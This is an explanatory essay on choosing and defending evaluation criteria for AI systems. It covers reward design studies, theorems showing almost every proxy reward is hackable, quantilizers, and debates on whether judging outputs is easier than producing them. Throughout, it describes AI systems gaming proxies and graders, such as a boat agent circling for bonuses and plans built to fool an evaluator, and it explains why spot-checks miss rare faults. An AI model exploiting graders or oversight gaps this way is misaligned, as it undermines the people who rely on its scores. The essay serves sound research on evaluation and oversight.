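The episode supports reading outputs, since people sensed something in conversation that the measurements missed. It is weaker evidence that criteria have to be discovered, because the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. OpenAI had no evaluator for sycophancy and no rule that would let a bad result stop the launch. Someone who believes in fixing criteria first would have asked for both.

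### Rewards fitted to one algorithm

Revising a score after watching results has its own drawbacks. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied this in reinforcement learning, where designers write a *reward function*, a rule that gives the agent a number for each situation. Of 24 experts they surveyed, 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error.

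The researchers' test task is a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent has 200 steps and should spend as many of them as possible not hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step, so it has to keep going back to the water. A reward function here is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Because the researchers know the true aim, they can check how well any reward function serves it.

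The researchers trained agents on 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by how long the agents stayed fed. Then they lowered the learning algorithm's discount factor, which controls how much the agent values later rewards, from 0.99 to 0.8. The ranking changed almost completely. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.07, where 1 means identical orders and about 0 means unrelated ones. When they compared 107 reward functions across four algorithms, the correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

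Booth and colleagues gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, more than half of them PhD students, an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings. Participants tried 4.1 reward functions on average. The researchers checked for overfitting among the 22 who had tried several and submitted one that worked at least in the easier layouts. For 15 of them (68%), a reward function they had tried and dropped did much better than their final choice under at least one of three standard algorithms. One person dropped a function that scored about 138,000 under one of these algorithms and submitted one that scored about 1,000 under the same algorithm. The researchers did not account for the algorithm each person had actually used, so the final choices may have suited those algorithms well even though they did not carry over to others.

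Many of the functions also described the wrong task. Of the 30 submitted, 25 worked when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 when they were in opposite corners. One participant gave the agent a reward of 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty and −1 for being both, so the agent's best plan was to stand at the water and drink forever.

Most participants had scored each situation by how good it seemed, forgetting that the algorithm adds up rewards over time. They could have made the same mistake in a function written in one sitting, so this result isn't evidence against revision itself. But it does show the limits of learning from outputs. Food and water moved to random corners each time a participant trained a new agent. If every layout was equally likely, someone who trained three agents, the minimum, had about a 30% chance of never seeing food and water in opposite corners.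 In that case, watching the runs could not have revealed a fault that appears only in that layout.

The study covers one toy problem with a known aim, which few real projects have, but its main advice applies widely. Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the true problem and once as a setting to tune to help the algorithm learn well. The retailer could likewise adjust its training score as often as it likes, provided it judges the finished assistant by a separate criterion.

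### A written reward as evidence

Another response is to treat the written reward as evidence of the aim rather than its definition. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, whose robot has to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She tests it on maps of dirt and grass, and her reward function leaves out lava because she never thought of it. A robot that optimises the function as written may drive through any lava it encounters. The paper proposes that the robot instead infer what Alice probably meant, given the maps she had in mind.

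They assume that a designer tends to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the training environment. Let *w* be a list of possible true weights, one for each kind of terrain. Let *φ* be the average amount of each terrain on the robot's route when it follows the written reward on the training maps. The product *w*·*φ* is then the true value of that behaviour, and the chance that a designer with aims *w* would write this reward is proportional to exp(*β* *w*·*φ*). A larger *β* means a more competent designer. Bayes' rule turns this round:

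*P*(*w* | written reward) ∝ *P*(*w*) × exp(*β* *w*·*φ*) / *Z*(*w*)

Here *P*(*w*) is how plausible the weights were beforehand, and *Z*(*w*) is the sum of the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written. The training maps contain no lava, so the lava entry in *φ* is zero whichever reward Alice writes. Her choice therefore gives no information about lava, and if it was equally plausible beforehand that lava is terrible or harmless, it still is.

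The robot then draws several sets of weights from this distribution and picks the route whose lowest score across those sets is highest. If one set gives lava −10 and another gives it +10, a route across two lava squares scores −20 for those squares in the worst case, so the robot will usually go around the lava.

In simulation, the method reliably avoided lava when the robot had a sensor for each terrain, and worked fairly well when the robot had only raw readings and no label for lava. It did much worse when Alice's reward depended on a classifier that first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The robot had to find a simple weighting of the raw readings that matched behaviour planned on those labels, and work out how uncertain that weighting was. The method's caution would also make the robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking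 the designer follow-up questions will be important.

Booth and colleagues see their results as support for this approach, because many of their experts wrote rewards that worked only in some layouts. But five of the 30 experts wrote rewards that failed even in the easier layouts. People who forget that rewards add up will err in the same direction each time, but the 2017 model treats design errors as independent and random, a limitation its authors acknowledge.

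*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, assumes that the designer implicitly knows the true reward, so the robot only has to recover it. In describing criteria drift, Shankar and colleagues question whether there is always a settled standard to recover. If Alice has no view on some new terrain until she sees the robot cross it, the robot cannot infer one from her earlier reward.

### Versioned criteria

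A team can revise its criteria between rounds of development and keep them fixed within each round. The retailer might freeze version 1 of its rubric, along with the judge and the test cases, while it improves the assistant. Staff who notice a new fault during the round write it down but don't change the score. At the end they read a sample of replies, agree on version 2 based on what they have seen, and start again. Nobody can change the criteria mid-round to suit the latest result, so the team keeps the main benefit of writing criteria first.

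Rescoring the older assistant under the new rules can reverse its comparison with the newer one. Suppose the March assistant passed 90% of cases under version 1 of the rules, and the April assistant passes 88% under version 2, which adds a rule against excessive apology. The April assistant appears to be worse, but if the March assistant passes only 82% under version 2, the April one is six points better.

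Relaxing a rule needs more justification than adding one. The retailer could reasonably stop requiring an order number in every reply if customers find it useless, but not just because the assistant keeps leaving it out. Writing down the reason for each change makes that kind of excuse easier to spot. The team also needs fresh held-out cases for each version, since staff will have read some of the old ones to write the new rules.

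Criteria can go out of date even if the system and its judge stay the same. *PromptOps* (2026) describes "judge drift", in which a fixed model judge's verdicts gradually stop matching those of the people it stands in for because user behaviour or company policy changes, or new kinds of case arrive. If the retailer starts selling furniture, a judge checked against parcel complaints may misjudge questions about assembly. So the team should regularly compare the judge's verdicts with those of staff, even when the pass rate looks healthy.

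A longer round gives the team more results it can compare, but it also gives the optimiser more time to find gaps in the frozen criterion.

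## The case that no fixed measure withstands strong optimisation

Some researchers think a strong enough optimiser will find gaps in any fixed criterion, so refining the criterion further only delays failure. Two mathematical results partly support this view, though neither proves it for every measure.

### Hackable proxies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when raising a proxy could ever make true quality worse. They use the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which an agent moves through a finite number of situations and takes an action in each. The agent's *policy* is its rule for acting, which may leave some choices to chance. The total reward that policy π earns on average is *J*(π). Let *J*₁ be the total under the true reward and *J*₂ the total under the proxy. The two rewards are *hackable* if there are two policies,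 π and π′, for which

*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′).

An optimiser that switches from policy π′ to policy π raises the proxy but lowers true quality. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are *unhackable*, and raising the proxy can never lower true quality.

Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1, but the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen. If the robot cleans the same rooms every day, this proxy is unhackable. A higher score means the robot cleans at least one more room out of the attic and bedroom, and losing the kitchen can at most cancel that gain. If the proxy also gives nothing for the bedroom, it becomes hackable. Cleaning only the attic then scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner values the two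 rooms twice as much.

Even the first proxy fails once the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic every day earns 1 under both rewards. A robot that cleans the whole house on 40% of days, and does nothing on the others, earns 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 in true reward but only 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 under the proxy. Replacing the second policy with the first would therefore raise the proxy reward from 0.8 to 1 but lower the true reward from 1.2 to 1.

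Skalse and colleagues prove that almost every proxy can be hacked, meaning that some change of policy raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. If the agent may use any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same total.

The cleaning robot also illustrates the idea behind the proof. Under both rewards, cleaning everything is the best policy and cleaning nothing is the worst. Mixing these two in different proportions gives a scale from 0 to 1 on which any other policy can be placed. The attic-only policy sits at 1/3 on the true scale (1 out of 3) and at 1/2 on the proxy scale (1 out of 2). Any mixture between those points, such as cleaning everything 40% of the time and nothing otherwise, beats the attic-only policy on true reward but loses to it on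 the proxy. Ruling out such mixtures requires every policy to have the same place on both scales, which makes the two rankings identical.

That argument works only for agents that can pick a plan at random and stick to it. For agents that choose afresh in each situation, the proof is geometric. Total reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each situation, so each reward function has one direction of steepest increase in the space of those frequencies. If the directions for two reward functions differ at all, some small step raises total reward under one and lowers it under the other.

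An evaluator can therefore rank single outputs perfectly and still be hackable. Suppose the retailer's assistant has three possible replies to a question, with true values of 0, 1 and 10, and the evaluator scores them 0, 9 and 10. An assistant that always gives the middle reply gets a score of 9 and a quality of 1, while one that picks evenly between the worst and the best averages 5 on both. The evaluator is hackable because training could move the assistant from the second pattern to the first, which raises the score but lowers quality. Optimisation can still end well, because the harm disappears if training continues until the assistant always gives the best reply. This fits Wahi's point that an error matters only if it changes the ranking.

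### Restricting the policies

Designers can rarely avoid the theorem by ignoring policies that nobody would use, because it applies to any set that contains a policy and all the small variations on it. Examples are the set of all policies within a fixed margin of the best proxy score and the set of all nearly deterministic policies. *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, Skalse's blog summary of the paper, adds the set of policies sufficiently close to a given starting policy. A KL penalty, which keeps a trained model near the original, therefore doesn't make a proxy unhackable, although it may limit the damage.

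By contrast, any finite list with at least two policies that behave differently has an unhackable proxy that neither copies the true ranking nor scores every policy the same. The cleaning robot without randomness is one example. But the summary calls this exception "unlikely to be very helpful in practice", because the proof finds the proxy by adjusting the true reward slightly until two policies tie, and a designer who could do that would already know the true reward.

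Skalse and colleagues accept that the definition is "arguably too strict", since it counts policies that score badly on the proxy but do great good, such as one where a dishwashing robot solves climate change. An optimiser is very unlikely to find such a policy and then abandon it for a higher score. The paper also cites Pan and colleagues (2022), who hand-built proxies for several environments and found that optimising them caused reward hacking in five of nine settings but not in the other four.

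*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the unhackable standard "clearly too restrictive" and offers a weaker one based on a reference policy, such as the system already in use. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under that policy, and it counts as hackable only if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy does. Suppose the robot's predecessor cleaned each room on half of all days, for a true reward of 1.5. A robot that maximises the attic-and-bedroom proxy earns at least 2, so that proxy passes. The attic-only proxy fails, because a robot that maximises it may clean only the attic and earn 1. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition to prove that, under its assumptions, the proxies its method produces are not hackable.

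A team usually wants to know whether the new system will be better than the old one, and the weaker definition addresses that directly. But it assumes that the optimiser finds the policy that maximises the proxy. Skalse and colleagues chose the stricter definition partly because real training often ends with a different policy.

### Omitted attributes

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) identify conditions under which an optimiser is bound to do harm. In their model, people value several attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is better. Resources are limited, so once they are fully used, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The optimiser maximises a proxy that includes only some of the attributes.

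Suppose the retailer's assistant can spend up to ten units of effort on each reply, divided between courtesy (*s*₁) and checking facts (*s*₂). True quality is √*s*₁ + √*s*₂, so each extra unit of either adds less than the one before. The proxy measures only courtesy. The assistant starts with one unit on courtesy and five on checking, which leaves four unused.

| Courtesy (the proxy) | Checking | True quality |
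|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

At first the optimiser can raise courtesy with the unused effort, and quality improves. Once that effort is used up, it has to take effort away from checking to raise courtesy further. Quality then falls while the proxy keeps rising, and the assistant ends up slightly worse than it began.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that if the optimisation converges, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the optimiser could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy, and raise the score again. This holds for any optimisation method that reaches the maximum.

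The harm depends on how far quality can fall. If a separate rule kept checking at four units or more, the optimiser would stop at six units of courtesy and four of checking. Quality would be 4.45, close to the best possible and well above the starting value. In the example, quality cannot fall below zero, so the loss is small. In practice it can fall much lower, since a false promise of a refund may be worse for the retailer than no reply.

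The second theorem gives the general condition for a guaranteed loss. Roughly, moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns or rising costs are enough to meet this condition, under some technical assumptions. When it holds, optimisation will end at or below any chosen level of quality if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a content recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and the community's well-being. They tried every pair of these as the proxy, and overall utility eventually fell below its starting value each time.

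The weak point is the assumption that optimisation continues to the end. Many improvements in real systems use slack, as the first four units in the table do, and some help several attributes at once, as when a clearer reply is both more courteous and easier to check. The model allows for this early on, but a team can't use it to work out how much slack remains.

### Revising the proxy during optimisation

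Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also studied what happens if a person can replace the proxy at regular intervals. Without further assumptions, the person can guarantee nothing better than breaking even, which they do by switching the optimiser off immediately. This is because an optimiser might give up a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy before anyone can react.

They therefore assume that the optimiser is efficient, meaning that it gives up an omitted attribute only when this frees resources for an included one. The person then compares each attribute's *sensitivity*, the amount of true quality an extra unit of resource would add if spent there. In the retailer's example this is 1/(2√*s*) for an attribute at level *s*, so courtesy starts at 0.50 and checking at 0.22. Courtesy is the right proxy until both attributes are at five units, when their sensitivities are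 equal and the person should stop.

More generally, if a proxy can include *J* attributes, the person should include the *J* most sensitive ones. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that small enough increases in this proxy also raise true quality. The person can keep updating the proxy until the *J* + 1 most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive. With two attributes, that point is the best possible outcome, but with more, the process may stop before reaching the best outcome. If the optimiser can also hold omitted attributes constant, a proxy that always pairs the most and least sensitive attributes reaches the best outcome, though holding them constant is hard without a full list of them.

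This offers some theoretical support for revising a rubric between rounds. But the person has to see every attribute, know which ones matter most at that moment, and act before the optimiser has changed much. The optimiser must also leave the person able to change the proxy. Developers who discover what they care about by reading outputs, as Shankar and colleagues found, would often not know which attributes matter most, and the model does not account for preferences that change along the way.

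### Harmless proxies

In Breakout, an Atari game in which the player knocks out bricks with a ball, an AI trained to maximise the score learns to play very well. The score is still an imperfect proxy. Bricks further back earn more points, so the AI tends to aim for them first, even if a person would prefer to finish the round quickly. This does no real harm, because the AI can only move a paddle and, barring bugs in the game, it can't earn a high score by playing badly.

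But confining an agent to a game is not enough alone. Skalse and colleagues mention an agent in a boat-racing game that went round in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the track. The boat game's score allowed a bad strategy that Breakout's did not.

A proxy may also look harmless only because the optimiser is weak. Skalse and colleagues describe a simulated runner for which a better optimiser discovered cartwheeling, which beat earlier results by so much that it broke the simulator. A team that finds no exploits with this year's model therefore hasn't shown that its evaluator will withstand a stronger one. The retailer's assistant writes free text to people who can act on it, so it has far more bad strategies available than a paddle does.

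### Optimising less

One response is to build an agent that stops short of the maximum. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group, proposed such an agent, called a *quantilizer*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains the motive with the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market and whose goal takes no account of whether it causes a crash. A maximiser may pick a plan that crashes the market, however rare such plans are among ordinary ones.

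A quantilizer starts from a base distribution *P* of ordinary actions, such as what competent people would do. It ranks these actions by the proxy, keeps the top fraction *q*, and draws one of them at random in proportion to their original probabilities. In the formula given in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), an action *x* in the top fraction has probability *P*(*x*)/*q* and any other action has probability zero, apart from a correction for ties at the threshold.

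No action therefore becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was before. If *c*(*x*) is a hidden cost that is never negative, then

expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × expected cost under *P*.

Suppose one in 10,000 ordinary replies from the retailer's staff makes a ruinous promise. A quantilizer with *q* = 1% makes such a promise at most once in 100 replies, even if the proxy ranks every reply containing one at the top. *Embedded Agency* compares this to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. Searching the whole heap for the apple with the highest score might select the rotten one.

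Best-of-*n* has a similar guarantee, since a given output is at most *n* times as likely to appear among *n* draws as in one. Best-of-100 therefore multiplies the expected hidden cost by at most 100, the same limit as for *q* = 1%.

The guarantee protects against harm only if harmful outputs are rare enough in the base distribution. If one ordinary reply in 100 makes a ruinous promise, the bound for *q* = 1% is 100%, which is no protection. Repetition also weakens the guarantee, because an agent that quantilizes each of five successive actions at *q* = 10% may make a harmful sequence up to 100,000 (10⁵) times as likely as under the base distribution. *When to use quantilization* points out that the original result treats whatever the proxy leaves out as a cost, never a benefit. The paper also suggests why the base rate of harm might be low when *P* comes from human demonstrations. A teacher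 writing the reward may forget some possible failures, but should remember the mistakes that teachers themselves often make.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects this kind of limit because it restricts good plans as much as bad ones. It also discusses a related option, *myopic* training, which ignores outcomes beyond a short horizon so that an agent learns nothing from the success of a long scheme. Farquhar and colleagues (2025) found that combining myopic training with approval of individual steps could prevent multi-step reward hacking, including in a test-driven programming task. It also reduces performance, but mainly on tasks that need long-range planning.

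### Exact definitions

Another response is to find a measure that continues to match the intended idea under heavy optimisation. John Wentworth, in *Why Agent Foundations?*, calls a mathematical definition that does this a "True Name". He starts with a story about a Soviet nail factory that made tiny, useless nails when planners rewarded the number of nails, and lumps of steel when they rewarded total weight. Wentworth disagrees with the many people who conclude that every measure must fail like this.

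His counterexample is a device that might leak secrets through stray radio signals. Requiring zero correlation between the radio signal and the secret signals inside would not rule out a leak. Suppose a secret is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, and the radio signal is its square. The correlation is zero, yet anyone who picks up a 0 knows the secret is 0. If the designers instead require zero *mutual information*, the two signals must be statistically independent, and no analysis of the radio signal can reveal the secret. In the squared example the mutual information is about 0.92 bits, so the device would fail this requirement.

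One commenter on the essay objects that nobody can confirm zero mutual information in a physical device. Two fair coins tossed three times each may give the same sequence by chance, and the sample would suggest a connection that does not exist. Wentworth replies that errors are tolerable if they are small everywhere. Suppose a proxy is never more than ε away from true quality. At the output with the highest proxy score, the proxy may be ε too high, and at the truly best output it may be ε too low. Choosing the first over the second therefore loses at most 2ε. If the retailer's judge were within two points of the truth for every possible reply, optimising against it could lose at most four points.

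The proxy in that argument can still be hackable by Skalse and colleagues' definition, but no single exploit can cause a loss of more than 2ε. The difficulty is that the proxy must be within ε on every reply. A judge that is within two points on 400 test cases may be 60 points out on a reply that nobody has written yet, and the optimiser searches for such replies. The commenter makes a similar point about systems that people can observe only from outside, since no finite sample establishes how they will behave later. Wentworth answers that designers can often build a system so that a property holds, even if checking arbitrary systems for it is impossible. For example, programmers write software that avoids infinite loops, although no general method can detect them all.

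Exact definitions exist in mathematics and cryptography, and Georgiev and colleagues' repaired triangle score is a small example. Wentworth offers none for human values or helpfulness, and he adds the caveat "insofar as such a thing exists". He points out that markets and reputation largely solved the problem of bad nails long before anyone had a robust mathematical account of either. He doesn't want to rely on the same luck with AI, because people also got markets and encryption badly wrong, and a flawed alignment method might look fine until it was too late. His argument is a good reason to look for exact definitions, but it doesn't provide any criteria for the retailer's rubric.

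### Agents that aim at a grader's verdict

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, thinks designers go wrong when they build an agent whose goal is a high mark from a grader. Suppose they want diamonds, and their grader predicts how many diamonds a smart person would expect each plan to produce. An agent that searches for the plan with the highest prediction is not aiming for diamonds themselves. If some plan would fool the grader into a vast overestimate, that plan serves the agent's goal better than an honest one, so the designers have to defend the grader against their own agent.

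Turner would rather have an agent whose own goal is to make diamonds. It could still mispredict the results of its plans, but a plan that exploited such an error would yield fewer diamonds, so the agent would have a reason to avoid it. He argues that such an agent does not need perfect values, because it isn't looking for cases that its values overrate.

Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that an agent trained on a reward need not end up pursuing it. The training algorithm uses reward to adjust the model's weights, and the model itself need not have any concept of reward. Rewarding a robot for putting away rubbish strengthens whatever computations led it to recognise, look for and put away rubbish. In his phrase, "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". He concludes that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not value their reward signal above all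 else, and that a reward function is not a statement of how good outcomes are. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer gwern disagrees and holds that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Whether trained models come to pursue the score is partly an empirical question.

If Turner is right, a training score can be useful without describing what the designers want. Skalse and colleagues reach a similar recommendation from the claim that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable. They advise developers to use such rewards to produce a policy in a safe, controlled setting, and then to validate the policy before deploying it. Validation also needs a criterion, but the policy has not been optimised against it.

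Critics reply that Turner's approach still depends on an evaluator during training, because somebody has to decide which behaviour to reward. If raters reward plans that produce pictures of diamonds because they mistake the pictures for real stones, the agent may learn to value pictures and then pursue them with all its ability. Even an agent with the right goal has to settle hard cases. It might find a cheaper process that adds impurities, and would then have to decide how impure a stone can be and still count as a diamond. The retailer's assistant, if its goal were to solve customers' problems, would have to decide whether a customer who stops replying has had the problem solved. An agent that gains from a generous answer has an incentive to stretch its own concepts, much as it would have an incentive to exploit an outside grader.

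Turner answers that he is describing how a trained agent should make decisions, and that using a grader in training is a separate matter. The distinction is fair, but developers also have to choose a training method, and his argument doesn't show that instilling a goal correctly is easier than building a robust grader.

His remedy also does not cover exploits that nobody was looking for, such as AlphaEvolve's exploit in the triangle problem. Training can produce these even in a model with no information that an evaluator exists, because each update reinforces whatever behaviour the evaluator overrates.

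## Is judging an output easier than producing it?

Setting criteria first is worthwhile only if someone can judge outputs with less effort, or more reliably, than they could produce good ones. If the retailer's policy expert needs an hour to check a reply that she could write in ten minutes, the company gains little by having an assistant draft it. Wei's verifier's law starts from tasks such as sudoku, where checking an answer is clearly easier than finding one. It is less clear how many other tasks resemble sudoku, or whether checking stays easy once an optimiser is searching for outputs that pass.

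### Finding and checking in P and NP

The usual argument that checking is easier is based on an idea from computer science. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in *polynomial time*, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of problems where every yes answer has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that NP also contains problems outside P, whose answers are easy to check but hard to find.

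Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* illustrates the difference with a route through 24,978 places in Sweden, which Keld Helsgaun found in March 2003. Anyone with the map data could confirm that it visited every place and was 855,597 units long. The route is therefore a short certificate for a yes answer to the question "is there a route of at most 855,597 units?" Membership in NP guarantees such certificates only for yes answers. Proving that no shorter route exists took researchers another fourteen months, and the full computation used the equivalent of about 85 years on one computer.

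A proof that P and NP differ would also guarantee nothing about tasks without an exact test. For example, it would not establish that support replies are easier to mark than to write, because no certificate shows that a reply is helpful. Complexity theory concerns how the difficulty of the hardest cases grows with input size, which may have little to do with a reply of ordinary length.

Even within NP, the gap between finding a solution and checking it can be smaller than experts assumed. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a long list of logical conditions. It held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) time for *n* variables and some fixed *c* above zero. The exponent in OpenAI's algorithm grows in proportion to *n* log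 log *n*/√(log *n*), slightly more slowly than *n*. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, a blog by two computer scientists, treats the hypothesis as refuted, though its author had not personally verified the proof. The new running time is still far from polynomial, so whether P equals NP remains open.

### Leike's claim

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, argues in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023) that evaluation is easier than generation in most fields, not just computer science. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they couldn't play in, and shoppers can choose between smartphones they couldn't build. People often miss bugs in a large program, but if a second model identifies the faulty line and an input that triggers the bug, they can check that claim fairly easily.

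He accepts some exceptions from cryptography. Encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption, and signing your name is easier than telling whether a scribble is your signature. But he thinks the claim holds for academic research, including the alignment research he hopes AI will do. He argues that if new ideas were as hard to evaluate as to invent, their inventors could not convince anyone else, and everybody would have to discover them separately.

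That argument shows that people can recognise many good ideas, but not that they can reject bad ideas optimised to look good, an objection Leike raises himself. His experimental evidence is modest. In a study of summaries, people who saw critiques written by a model found more flaws than people without them, but he describes the effect as fairly subtle. The study also compared two ways of judging summaries, so it didn't test whether judging them is easier than writing them.

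### Wentworth and Christiano

Wentworth, who wants exact definitions that survive optimisation ("True Names"), thinks it is close to circular to cite NP as evidence that judging is easier than producing. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so at most it shows that checking is easier than finding when checking is easy. His counterexample is writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running. This is easy, since one line that prints a word will do, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts.

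A reader of Wentworth's post offered a simpler example. Multiplying the primes 89 and 97 gives 8,633. Someone given only 8,633 could check whether it is a product of exactly two primes by dividing it by each prime in turn, and would find a factor on the twenty-fourth try. When the primes are hundreds of digits long, a computer can still multiply them instantly, but nobody knows a practical way to recognise such a product from the number alone. Checking becomes easy if the maker also supplies the two primes. Similarly, a programmer can supply a proof that a program halts, and the evaluator can reject any program whose proof is too hard to follow. Both examples therefore concern outputs that come without evidence.

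Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop training from human feedback, replied that most people's intuition that judging is easier comes from everyday work, not from NP. Reviewing a paper takes less effort than writing one, and investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. He compared the halting example to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. It is hard to tell whether a pile barely over six inches qualifies, but the customer can ask for a taller one. Similarly, an evaluator who can't tell whether a program halts can reject it and ask for another.

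Wentworth answered that the problem is adversaries, not borderline cases. An evaluator has to handle any output it is given, and an adversary will look for one that seems clearly fine to both the software and the person behind it, so nobody sends it back. He also thinks the everyday examples are a biased sample, because people tend to delegate work they can easily check. Reviewers manage only because nobody expects them to find every error, and writing secure software is easier than verifying that someone else's software is secure.

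Christiano said that a meaningful chance of catching fraud is enough for delegation. That standard suits small, repeated faults that can be put right, but it gives little protection against a single fault that can't. Suppose the retailer's staff check a random 5% of replies and recognise every wrongful refund they see. If the assistant promises 50 wrongful refunds, the staff have a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of catching at least one. If it makes a single ruinous promise, they have a 5% chance of catching it.

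Christiano mainly argued that people can divide the work of judging. Finding a flaw is hard because an attacker can hide it in one place while the defender has to search everywhere. Confirming a correct report of a flaw is much easier, so other AI systems could search for flaws and people could check their reports. He challenged Wentworth to produce a security hole that people would struggle to confirm even after someone had pointed it out.

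Another reader objected that confirming that no flaw exists is a different task from finding one. A team can ask a model for a bug, fix it and ask again, but when the model finds no more bugs, the team still has to decide whether the code is safe. The same was true of the Swedish route. Anyone could have checked a shorter route within minutes, but proving that no shorter route existed took over a year.

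Finally, Wentworth argued that people would mostly fail to notice flaws they cannot recognise, so never having seen one is very weak evidence that they are rare. Christiano replied that some flaws are harder to recognise than others, and researchers can look for ones that take one, ten or a hundred hours to confirm. In software, they don't have to follow the reasoning, because whoever claims to have found a security hole can demonstrate it by breaking in. He had looked at some entries from a contest for programs with hidden malicious behaviour, and thought laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once someone explained it.

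Christiano seems right about software, where a demonstration can settle the argument. His reply is weaker for outputs that nobody can test safely, such as a plan whose harm would appear only after people carried it out. In another discussion, Wentworth said evaluation is easy mainly in fields that already have exact definitions, such as mathematics and physics. Christiano countered that people recognise a good definition more easily than they invent one, and that judging an output can be difficult but still easier than producing it.

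### OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

Mathematics ought to be a favourable case for Leike's claim, and mathematicians had to judge AI proofs in bulk after OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 6 October 2026. The manuscripts were in 372 groups of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that each result took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

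The others need human readers, and International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that experts typically take months or years to review a major result. Leike's examples compare how well people judge work with how well the same people produce it. Judging is still easier by that comparison, since mathematicians had failed to solve many of these problems themselves. But a team that supervises AI has to compare how fast it can judge with how fast the AI can produce, and by that measure the mathematicians were far slower.

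They did find some errors quickly. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 more manuscripts to fix problems in proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. This fits Christiano's point that people can easily confirm a flaw once someone has located it. The number of errors still in the collection is unknown. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told *Scientific American* that he expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae reports that his concern is with the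 proofs that have no Lean version.

The disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, which researchers had worked with since 1999, better supports Leike's view. OpenAI announced its proof on 26 October, and by 28 October two researchers had posted simpler versions, Computational Complexity reports. Experts can evidently absorb some machine proofs in days, but others are much less accessible. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, which OpenAI was withholding while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it.

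Once an argument is written in Lean, a computer can do most of the work of checking it. Writing the Lean version need not take long either. Mint reports that OpenAI's model spent about 88 hours solving the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and 17 hours on formalisation and verification. But people still have to judge whether the Lean code matches the written paper. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that it does not in this case. Hindustan Times reports that Hansen thinks the code probably does solve the problem, but by a different argument from the one in the paper. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

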